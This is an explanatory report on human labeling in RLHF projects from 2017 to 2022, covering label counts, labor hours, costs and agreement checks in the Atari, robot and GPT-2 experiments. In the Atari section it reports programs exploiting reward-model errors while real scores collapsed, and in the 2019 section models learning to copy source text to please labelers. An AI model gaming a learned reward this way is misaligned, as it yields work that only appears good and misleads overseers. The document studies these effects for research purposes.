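# Human labeling in RLHF projects, 2017 to 2022: volume, workforce, hours, cost and quality checks

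## What human labelers do in RLHF and how their work is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the model does, and the model learns by trial and error to raise that number. This works well for games that keep score, but nobody can write down such a rule for a good summary or a helpful answer. Most people can still say which of two summaries is better, and RLHF derives the reward from such choices.

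RLHF took its modern form in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Within five years OpenAI was using it to make general-purpose language models follow instructions, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes it today as part of "post-training", the work that makes a raw language model useful, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. RLHF depends on labelers, the people researchers pay or ask to do the judging, and therefore on how much judging a project can afford.

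### One pass through the procedure

The model in training, or policy, first produces outputs. People compare two or more of them and choose the best. Researchers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran these steps at the same time. The policy kept acting while a person compared video clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and the reward model kept updating on the person's choices.

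RLHF uses a reward model because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, and people are too slow and too expensive to score all of it. With a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. In OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used at most 60,000 human-labeled samples for the reward model and two million training episodes for the policy, or about 33 episodes for every label.

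Later language-model projects usually added a step before labelers ranked outputs. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers first wrote demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. The model was trained on these and then produced outputs for labelers to rank. The final stage, reinforcement learning against the reward model, used a further set of prompts (requests for the model to answer) for which people made no judgments. This stage also penalized the model for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the labelers saw.

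Projects differ in when they collect the judgments. Online collection gathers them continuously while the policy trains, batched collection gathers them in rounds with a training run between rounds, and offline collection gathers them once, before training starts. These terms are not always used consistently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses both "batch" and "offline" for alternating between large batches of labels and retraining. Timing affects quality because an online system may have trained on a careless labeler's answers before anyone notices the problem.

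### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each output a single number, r. To connect those numbers to people's choices, most projects use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A labeler should therefore pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result as 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

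During training, the researchers know which output the labeler chose and adjust the reward model's scores to make that choice more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the labeler picks A and about 1.31 if the labeler picks B. Picking B pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Labelers never supply the scores, which come entirely from fitting the model to many choices at once.

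The formula allows for disagreement on close calls but treats errors on obvious cases as extremely rare. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap becomes.

### Pairs, choices, rankings, demonstrations and prompts

Reports on RLHF projects often give one headline number of "labels", "comparisons" or "data points", and these may count quite different pieces of work.

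| Unit | What the labeler does | Pairwise preferences from one item |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Picks the better of two outputs | 1 |
| Choice among four | Picks the best of four outputs | 3 |
| Ranking of four | Puts four outputs in order | 6 |
| Ranking of nine | Puts nine outputs in order | 36 |
| Demonstration | Writes or performs an example answer | None |
| Prompt | Depends on the project | Anything from none to 36 or more |

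Comparing a pair is the simplest case, but projects differ in the answers they allow. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They recorded the first answer as a tie and dropped the pair from the data after the second, so the time spent on that pair produced no label. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

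Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four outputs, which spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more outputs. Each answer shows that the winner beats the other three, but not how those three rank. Picking the best of four is also harder than picking the better of two. If one output scores a point higher than each of its rivals, the formula predicts that it wins 73% of the time in a pair, while the four-way version predicts 48%.

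A full ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, because matching each output with the K−1 others counts every pair twice. A ranking of 4 outputs therefore gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of 9 gives 36. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank 4 to 9 outputs at a time to speed up collection.

Those 36 pairs depend on one another. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 orders, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers have about 69 billion possible combinations, so the ranking carries much less information than 36 separate judgments would. This caused a problem in training for Ouyang and colleagues. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorized its training examples and did worse on new ones) after a single pass. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together.

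*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compared two ways of learning from rankings. One splits each ranking into pairs. The other models the ranking whole, as a choice of the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. Under the simplifying assumption that the reward is a linear function of known features, both methods converge on the right answer as data accumulates, but the whole-ranking method makes better use of each ranking.

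For a demonstration, the labeler writes an answer, from a few words to a long text, which the project uses to train the policy by imitation. This is different work from comparing outputs, so adding demonstrations to comparisons gives a total with no clear meaning. Prompt counts are the hardest to interpret because the amount of labeling per prompt varies so much. If labelers rank four outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, the rankings yield 6,000 pairs; if they rank nine, the rankings yield 36,000. Another 1,000 prompts used in the reinforcement-learning stage yield no pairs, because nobody labels them.

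The number of labels can exceed the number of items because some items are labeled more than once. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each and included the repeats in their totals, so 100 different queries would produce 120 labels.

### From labels to hours

Where a paper gives the number of labels and the typical time for each, the conversion is simple:

hours = labels × seconds per label / 3,600

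In the 2017 experiments, people took three to five seconds on an average comparison. At that rate, the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated-robot task would take 35 to 58 minutes. This is consistent with the 30 minutes to five hours of human time they report for their experiments with real people.

An estimate of labeling hours must use the same unit for the time and the count. If ranking nine outputs takes five minutes, 1,000 rankings take about 83 hours. Each ranking yields 36 pairs, so multiplying the five minutes by the 36,000 pairs instead would wrongly give 3,000 hours.

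Even a correct conversion gives only a lower bound on the labor in a project, because it counts only the time labelers spent on judgments that ended up in the data. Ziegler and colleagues are unusually open about the other labor. To find good workers, they had people answer quality-control questions that the experiments never used, and they discarded the work of those who did badly. They write that this extra labor could easily exceed the labeling itself for a short training run, but was modest for their longer runs.

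Some projects also spent time on training, screening or evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers to complete a training course before they started, and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post. They also report significant researcher time in addition to thousands of labeler hours. Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test, and later had labelers evaluate the finished models. Multiplying the number of items by the time per item leaves out most of this work, and the amount left out varies by project. Two such estimates are therefore only roughly comparable, even when both are based on pairs.

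### Checking work that has no answer key

A company that pays people to transcribe recordings can check the transcripts against a correct version. Most RLHF tasks have no correct version. Ziegler and colleagues say outright that their queries lack "unambiguous ground truth", above all when the two outputs are similar, as they often are when both come from the same policy. One summary may be accurate and clumsy, the other fluent and incomplete, and two careful people can weigh those faults differently. (Games and simulated robots are partly an exception: where the task has a built-in score, researchers can compare the trained policy with one that learned from the score itself.)

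What remains is to compare one person's answer with another's. Researchers do this in three ways, each of which bears on a different question.

Researcher-labeler agreement is the share of test items on which a labeler and a researcher choose the same output. It measures whether the labeler applies the researchers' standard, so projects use it to decide whom to hire and keep. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, used it as one criterion for selecting labelers.

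Labeler-labeler agreement is how often two labelers choose the same output when judging the same item. It measures consistency within the workforce. Labelers who all rely on the same shortcut will often agree, but they may be judging something the researchers do not care about.

Agreement between researchers is the benchmark for both. If the researchers who wrote the instructions agree on only three items in four, it makes little sense to expect higher agreement from the labelers.

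Some papers confuse these measures. The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives two figures for agreement between authors and labelers, but its appendix lists the same figures as agreement between labelers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) repeats the main text's version.

An agreement rate also depends on how many outputs labelers choose between. Two people answering at random will agree on half of all pairs but only a quarter of choices among four, so 60% agreement is weak for pairs and fairly strong for choices among four. A fair comparison has to correct for chance. Agreement also depends on how difficult the items are. Under the reward model's formula, a gap of 1 between two outputs' scores gives each labeler a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Two labelers choosing independently will then agree only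 about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). With a gap of 3, they will agree 91% of the time. A low agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the labelers were careless or the choices were close.

Every such check costs money because it requires paying another person to label an item that already has a label. Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more of them, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money. Their agreement rates come from the smaller share of items that more than one person judged.

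To compare projects, a reader needs to know how many labels each one collected and in what unit, who made them and in how many hours, how the researchers checked the work, and what it all cost.

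## Simulated robots and Atari games, 2017 to 2018: minutes to hours of feedback

By 2017 researchers had been training programs on human ratings and rankings for several years, but on much simpler problems. In some of this work, the program learned only while a person was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use the kind of large neural networks that had learned Atari games from the score, which needed far more practice than a person could realistically watch. Each of their Atari programs trained for 50 million time steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Watching all of that play for a single game would take one person more than five months full-time.

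With a reward model, people judged only a sample of the agent's behavior. An Atari run used 5,500 comparisons of two clips, each 25 steps long, so labelers saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. A simulated robot learning to do a backflip accumulated about 70 hours of experience, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The 900 comparisons used to teach it contain 30 to 60 minutes of footage, or around 1% of that experience. DeepMind's blog post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), put the share at around 0.1%, which is too low for either case.

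### What the labelers did

Clip length affected how long labeling took. Very short clips saved little time because labelers still needed a moment to understand the situation. For longer clips, judging time rose roughly in proportion to length. The researchers looked for the shortest clips in that range and settled on one to two seconds. In tests on the robot tasks, single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently.

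Contractors signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page and used the arrow keys to choose between clips. They had one or two sentences of instruction for each task, plus some general guidance. Those judging Ant, a four-legged robot, had to choose mainly by whether it was standing upright and use speed to the right as a tiebreaker. Those judging Atari games first played the game themselves for five minutes. They were to judge only what happened in the clip, so having more lives left did not count in a player's favor.

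Labeling had to continue while the program trained. For each Atari game, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of an untrained program's play, then asked for fewer and fewer as training went on. When they instead collected all the labels at the start, using simulated labelers, some of the Pong programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. A project like this therefore needs people available throughout training, which took about a day for an Atari game, even though the judging takes only a few hours.

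### Who labeled which tasks

The paper's abstract describes the preferences as "non-expert". That description fits most of the standard benchmark tasks, but the authors themselves labeled all the new behaviors, which had no ready-made score.

| Task | Comparisons | Labelers | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors | About 35 to 60 minutes each |
| Reacher and Cheetah (robot tasks) | 700 each | An author, for lack of time | About 35 to 60 minutes each |
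| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | About 5 hours each |
| Backflip by Hopper, a one-legged robot | 900 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Half-Cheetah moving forward on one leg | 800 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors | About an hour |

Five hours of labeling for an Atari game works out to about 3.3 seconds per answer, near the fast end of the usual three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues did one human-labeled run per task, so the whole paper used about 47,000 human comparisons. At three to five seconds each, these would take 39 to 65 hours.

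Both companies' posts suggest that a single person labeled the backflip. OpenAI credits it to about 900 bits of feedback from "a human evaluator", and Leike and colleagues write of 900 pieces of feedback "from a human". Leike and colleagues also give the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach the system, which doesn't match the paper. Most likely one of the authors did the labeling, and so the backflip is weak evidence of what an untrained contractor could achieve in an hour. (The contractors' instructions do cover the new version of Enduro, so contractors may have labeled it at some point, but the paper credits the authors with the feedback behind the published result.)

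OpenAI also compared training the backflip from feedback with writing a reward function by hand. Its researchers spent two hours writing the function, and they judged the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one trained from feedback. Feedback also took less human time, even with a researcher doing the labeling.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

For the benchmark tasks, the researchers hid the built-in score from the program and used it to write a synthetic labeler that always preferred the clip with the higher score. They trained some programs on the synthetic labeler's answers and others on people's answers, which let them measure how much worse human labels were than perfect ones.

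On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did significantly better, apparently because the instruction to prefer an upright robot helped it learn. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40% fewer.

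Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelers made errors, that contractors working on the same run judged inconsistently, and that they worked at an uneven pace. Because the program changes during training, a contractor who answers hundreds of questions in one sitting sees many clips from one stage and few from others. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The researchers did not measure the effect of each problem separately. They also compared only one human-labeled run per task with averages of three or five synthetic runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

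The reward model's 10% allowance for random answers, or about 5% wrong answers on clear cases, was also assumed rather than measured.

The comparison with synthetic labels measures the trained program, not the labels themselves. A poor result may mean that labelers were careless or that they wanted something other than a high score. Labels that differ from the score can also improve the program. In Enduro, a program learning from the score has little to learn from because it rarely passes another car by chance. Human labelers rewarded any progress toward passing, and the program trained on their labels did better than one trained by the same method on the real score. In Q*bert, the program trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

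Later experiments in simulated control have also found human labels slightly worse than scripted ones on average. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs trained on human labels averaged 75.5 points over seven datasets, against 78.6 with scripted labels. Most of the difference came from two datasets for a walking robot. Inconsistency between labelers may do more harm when the labels come from a crowd. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that no method fitted a set of crowdsourced labels well, and suggests this is because the labels mix several different sets of preferences.

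### What an Atari run cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run in a footnote that appears in the full version of their paper but not in the conference version. They used a virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics chip, at about $700 a month. Training took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. The US minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, according to the Department of Labor's *What is the federal minimum wage?*, so the labor would cost about $36, or 0.7 cents per label.

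They concluded from this that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. The costs are consistent with this. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch all 926 hours of play would have cost about $6,700. With the reward model, the whole run cost about $61. Halving the number of labels would save another $18, and eliminating them would still leave $25 for computing.

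However, $36 is a low estimate of the labor cost. It is based on the legal minimum wage rather than what the contractors earned. At $15 an hour, the same labels would cost $75, three times as much as the computing. The estimate also leaves out the five minutes of practice, any waiting when the server ran out of clips, and the researchers' own time.

The conclusion also depends on using tasks that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds. Leike and colleagues wrote that the number of comparisons, which ran from several hundred to several thousand per task, would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) also warned that feedback on harder tasks, such as cooking a meal or sending emails, could be expensive. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the paper, told the publication that people might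 convey more in less time if they could give feedback in words or point to the parts of the screen that showed good behavior. These concerns are compatible with the footnote, because harder tasks take longer to label, and the ratio of labor to computing did change in later projects.

On simple robot tasks, the number of labels kept falling. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons instead of 900. Their program first explored on its own, so the earliest clips showed varied behavior. It also reused old experience, rescoring all of it whenever the reward model changed. As in 2017, the authors did the labeling. At the footnote's price per label, the 850 comparisons they saved would have cost about $6.

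### Demonstrations and label noise

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), again from DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to get more out of each hour of human time in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and they estimated that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per person per hour, so they added demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games, or 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The program learned to imitate these recordings before it began training on comparisons.

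The team tested four label budgets per game. The hours below are based on the team's working rate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, somewhat slower than the rate in the 2017 footnote.

| Comparisons per game | Labeling time |
|---|---|
| 6,800 | 9.1 hours |
| 3,400 | 4.5 hours |
| 1,700 | 2.3 hours |
| 1,133 | 1.5 hours |

A synthetic labeler did most of the labeling. Contractors with no reinforcement learning experience labeled only at the two larger budgets, and only for programs that also had demonstrations. If they covered all nine games at both budgets, they made 91,800 comparisons in about 122 hours. They labeled a batch of new clips about every six hours. At that pace a full run lasted about ten days, even though the largest budget needed only nine hours of labeling.

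Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but the benefit varied widely between games. In Q*bert, a program trained on demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained on 6,800 comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone produced no progress. A program that plays at random almost never does anything worth preferring in these games, so more labels would not have helped. In Enduro, the expert played relatively badly and the demonstrations made the program play worse.

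The researchers could also turn demonstrations into labels without extra human work. They paired clips of the program's early play with clips of the expert's play and automatically marked the expert's as better. At the largest budget, this added 1,000 labels to the first 500. The extra labels helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

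Human labels again did about as well as synthetic ones in most games. They did better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To find out how much of the difference came from simple mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic labeler give wrong answers at several fixed rates. They estimated their contractors' mistake rate at 5% to 10%, one to two times the rate the reward model allowed for. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips contain none, so the program depends on a few informative labels.

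Labeling mistakes therefore explain little of the shortfall in Pong and Breakout. The contractors there cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the programs sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors marked down clips in which the player died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the program became passive. More careful labeling would not have fixed these problems, because the contractors were rewarding something other than the score.

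The team also could not safely reuse a finished reward model to avoid more labeling. When it trained new programs from scratch on reward models from successful runs, with no new labels, the programs in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Their predicted reward rose while their real scores collapsed. When labeling continued during training, people could rate such behavior lower as soon as it became common.

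## The first OpenAI language-model project, 2019: 60,000 labels and a quality failure

In the Atari experiments, people labeled throughout training, so they could mark down bad behavior as soon as it became common. OpenAI did the same in its first RLHF project on language models, but text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip and gives labelers more ways to cut corners. Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web pages. Freelancers labeled the text through Scale AI, a data-labeling company.

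### Two style tasks and two summarization tasks

For the style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt of about 25 to 50 words for up to 18 more words. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive one in the other. For the summarization tasks, the model summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers saw up to about 375 words of source text and four summaries of roughly 40 to 55 words each.

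For the style tasks, 5,000 labels were enough to train a model that labelers preferred to the untuned GPT-2 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each label was a choice among four continuations. Training on 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement. On sentiment, labelers also preferred the 5,000-label model 77% of the time to one trained using an automatic classifier of product reviews.

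Ziegler and colleagues suggest that so few labels were enough because a model like GPT-2 can tell positive text from negative after a handful of examples. Labelers also only had to judge style, while a penalty for drifting away from the original model kept the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers removed that penalty, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily".

Summarization took many more labels. For each of the two sources, the researchers trained three models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels respectively, and two more on 60,000 labels each. The well-known figure of 60,000 is therefore the count for one model, not for the whole project. If all ten models had separate labels, the total was 450,000. Testing added about 67,600 judgments, more than the number of labels used in the largest training run. The paper reports 22 head-to-head comparisons between summarizers,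 each on 1,024 articles with three labelers per article.

### Why labelers saw four options

Most of the reading in a summarization task is in the source text. A labeler comparing two summaries of a 375-word article reads about 485 words and supplies one pairwise preference. With four summaries, the labeler reads about 595 words, or 23% more, and supplies three. The reward model learns from these choices through a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

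P(option i is chosen) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10, which could in principle carry more information per label. But good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed. Ratings also made cheating harder to detect, because if most honest scores were 7 or 8, a labeler who always answered 7 or 8 could pass the checks.

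Neither the paper nor Scale AI's account of the project gives the time or price per label, but the time can be roughly estimated from reading speed. At 240 words a minute, 595 words take about two and a half minutes, so 60,000 labels would take around 2,500 hours if labelers read everything. At the same speed, 5,000 style items of 100 to 120 words each would take about 40 hours. Labelers who could pick a summary without reading the article would finish far sooner.

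### Checking freelancers at 5,000 labels an hour

The researchers had to collect labels while the summarization models trained. They fitted a reward model to a first set of labels, then refitted it 19 times as more came in. They collected labels faster at the start, so halfway through training they had three-quarters of the labels due after the first set. Training paused if labeling fell behind schedule.

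Scale AI had to return answers to OpenAI in under 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour, according to its *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019). Scale normally had several people work on each task. It also held finished batches until it knew more about the people who had labeled them, and had doubtful items relabeled. The deadline ruled out both safeguards, so each answer sent to OpenAI came from just one person.

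The main remaining check used benchmark items with known answers. OpenAI supplied short written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that its researchers had labeled. A small group of trusted labelers learned the task from these, then each labeled the same set of items independently. An item became a benchmark if nearly all of them agreed on the answer. Scale mixed benchmarks into the freelancers' real work, used the answers to estimate each person's reliability, and removed those who did badly. It showed more benchmarks to anyone whose work seemed to be getting worse. Each day, Scale also had workers relabel a sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labeled.

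Five people answered each query in a 5% subset, so the 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different queries. The totals exclude answers to benchmark items and work that Scale discarded, and the paper doesn't give a number for either.

The benchmarks were easier than the real work because trusted labelers agree most readily on easy items. Scale AI accepted this because it mainly wanted to exclude people who were guessing or unqualified, while leaving room for honest differences of opinion. The benchmarks also used outputs from the untuned GPT-2, so they began to look different from the real tasks as training changed the model's writing. An attentive freelancer could have told them apart.

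A freelancer could also pass the benchmarks with a shortcut. On the descriptiveness task, the most descriptive continuation was very often the longest, and some labelers apparently began choosing by length. According to Scale AI, choosing this way would have passed its quality threshold and been "far more lucrative than acting honestly", which implies that faster workers earned more. The company noticed because the average time per task had fallen and an audit showed lower quality. It then added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong.

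### How often labelers and authors agreed

To evaluate the sentiment and Reddit labels afterwards, the researchers sampled 100 of the queries that five freelancers had answered, and two authors labeled each one. An appendix to the paper gives these rates of agreement on the best of four options:

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
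| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text reports 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labelers, but its table gives these figures for agreement between two labelers. The table is more likely to be right, because it lists each pairing separately with a margin of error. Later reviews took their numbers from the main text. These include the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues and *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, a workshop paper by an overlapping team, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues.

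The two versions suggest different problems. In the main text, labelers matched the authors better on summaries than on sentiment, but in the table they matched them worse on summaries. On sentiment, labelers agreed with an author slightly more often than with each other, as one would expect if everyone had the same goal and the labelers made more mistakes. On summaries, they agreed with each other more than with an author, which suggests that they shared a standard the authors did not hold. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance. The sampled queries also came from the untuned model, so they don't show how labelers judged the summaries that the trained models wrote.

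The authors did not agree with each other very often either, only 60% of the time. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, argue that such low agreement makes researchers a doubtful baseline. They recommend refining the criteria until experts agree well enough before measuring labelers against the experts.

### How the models learned to copy

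Under the summarization instructions, labelers were to choose a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They were to penalize any information not in the source. The instructions did not mention copying.

GPT-2 was bad at summarizing before tuning. OpenAI's researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each dataset and found only six accurate in each set. It occasionally copied a sentence from the original text, and such a sentence was usually true. A copied sentence is also quick to check because a labeler only has to find it in the text, while checking a paraphrase means understanding both versions and comparing them. Labelers therefore had reason to choose summaries with copied sentences both for accuracy and to save time.

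The reward model learned from these choices to give copied text high scores, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to copy more. The table below combines the paper's results with the copying rates in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Each cell gives the Reddit figure first, then the news figure.

| Summaries | Sentences copied from the source | Accurate, out of 30 | How often labelers preferred the 60,000-label model |
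|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 60,000 labels | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| The same, followed by 60,000 labels | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 1% / 3% | Not reported | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | All | Not reported | 45% / 40% |

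The model trained on 60,000 labels did very well when labelers compared its summaries with human-written ones. However, the last row shows that labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source, which anyone can extract without training a model, to the model's summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because they did not always copy from the same place. The news model began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative preamble. The labels may not have caused this behavior, since the untuned model also skipped preambles.

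The model copied much less when it was first trained on human-written summaries. This version also scored best on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with the reference summaries. But it often paraphrased badly, swapping names or merging sentences in ways that made them false, so the researchers had no model that was both original and reliably accurate.

### Two explanations

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that labelers penalized false statements, and the model learned to copy because that was the easiest way to be accurate. On this account, the labelers followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

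The other explanation is that labelers used copying as a shortcut. In OpenAI's post, the researchers say they think labelers saved time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Labelers preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. Accuracy alone can't explain this, because the researchers found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

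The researchers inferred this rule from the labelers' choices and did not observe anyone using it. The inference is more plausible because freelancers from the same company, Scale, sped up on the descriptiveness task when they found a shortcut. Benchmarks may have missed copying for the same reason they first missed choosing by length. If one summary out of four was copied and the others contained errors, trusted labelers would readily agree on the copied one, and the item would become a benchmark that labelers using the shortcut would answer correctly. Hagendorff and Fabi also list time pressure from being paid per summary as one possible reason labelers miss errors.

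Calling this a labeling failure assumes that the researchers' judgment was correct. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that testing labelers against the designers' own answers treats them as an extension of the designers, who may then overrule them freely. If labelers were instead meant to represent the public, their preference for copied sentences would be a reason to reconsider what a good summary is. Ziegler and colleagues clearly wanted labelers to apply the researchers' judgment, since they trained them on their own examples. The labelers also chose copied sentences to save time, so their choices are poor evidence of what the public wants from a summary.

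The final tests could not settle this because they used the same pool of freelancers and the same instructions. The paper calls this "perilous". Such a test shows only that the model has learned to please these labelers. The authors routinely judged outputs themselves during the project, but they were uneasy about publishing their own ratings and did so only for the accuracy check on 30 articles from each source.

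### What the last 30,000 labels added

Increasing the labels from 30,000 to 60,000 had no consistent effect. On Reddit, labelers preferred the 60,000-label model to the 30,000-label model only 40% of the time, but to the 15,000-label model 79% of the time. On news, they preferred it to the 30,000-label model 62% of the time, but to the 15,000-label model only 47% of the time.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports "significant returns to data volume" on ROUGE, but its figures support this only for Reddit, where the average score rose from 10.1 to 11.0 and then 11.2 as the number of labels increased. On news, the score went from 29.6 to 27.0 to 28.7, so the model with the fewest labels did best. Each comparison used 1,024 articles, so the choice of articles explains little of this. However, training runs vary a great deal, and repeating them with human labels was too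 expensive. These results can't show whether more labels of better quality would have helped. The paper concludes that data quality was probably the limiting factor.

### The case against fully online collection

Online collection seemed to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the online model to an offline model, trained only on judgments of the untuned model's output, by 65% to 35% on news and 64% to 36% on Reddit. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries. The two methods did equally well on the style tasks.

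However, it was a poor test of offline collection. The researchers initially expected online collection to be crucial, so they had Scale label the offline data under the same tight deadline, without the slower checking that offline collection allows.

Online collection made it hard to keep out bad labels. By the time a careless freelancer was identified through the benchmarks, some of that person's answers had already gone to OpenAI and into the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after. As a result, the preference for copying went undetected and unpunished.

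Running labeling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning at the same time also complicated the engineering. A bug in any of them stopped everything, and the team often had to switch to offline runs to find it. One bug reversed the sign of the reward on the sentiment task. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The text was still fluent English because the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggest that any labeler should be able to halt a run, as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the line.

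Collecting labels more slowly would not make the judgments less ambiguous, and averaging more labels helps only partly. Ziegler and colleagues propose asking people to describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction, because two labelers who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

For future projects, the researchers decided to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed during each training run. Each new batch would still show labelers the model's latest mistakes, but the researchers would have time to check the labels before training on them. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan for Reddit summaries in 2020 and kept only labelers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

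## Reddit summaries, 2020: a trained workforce and continuous agreement checks

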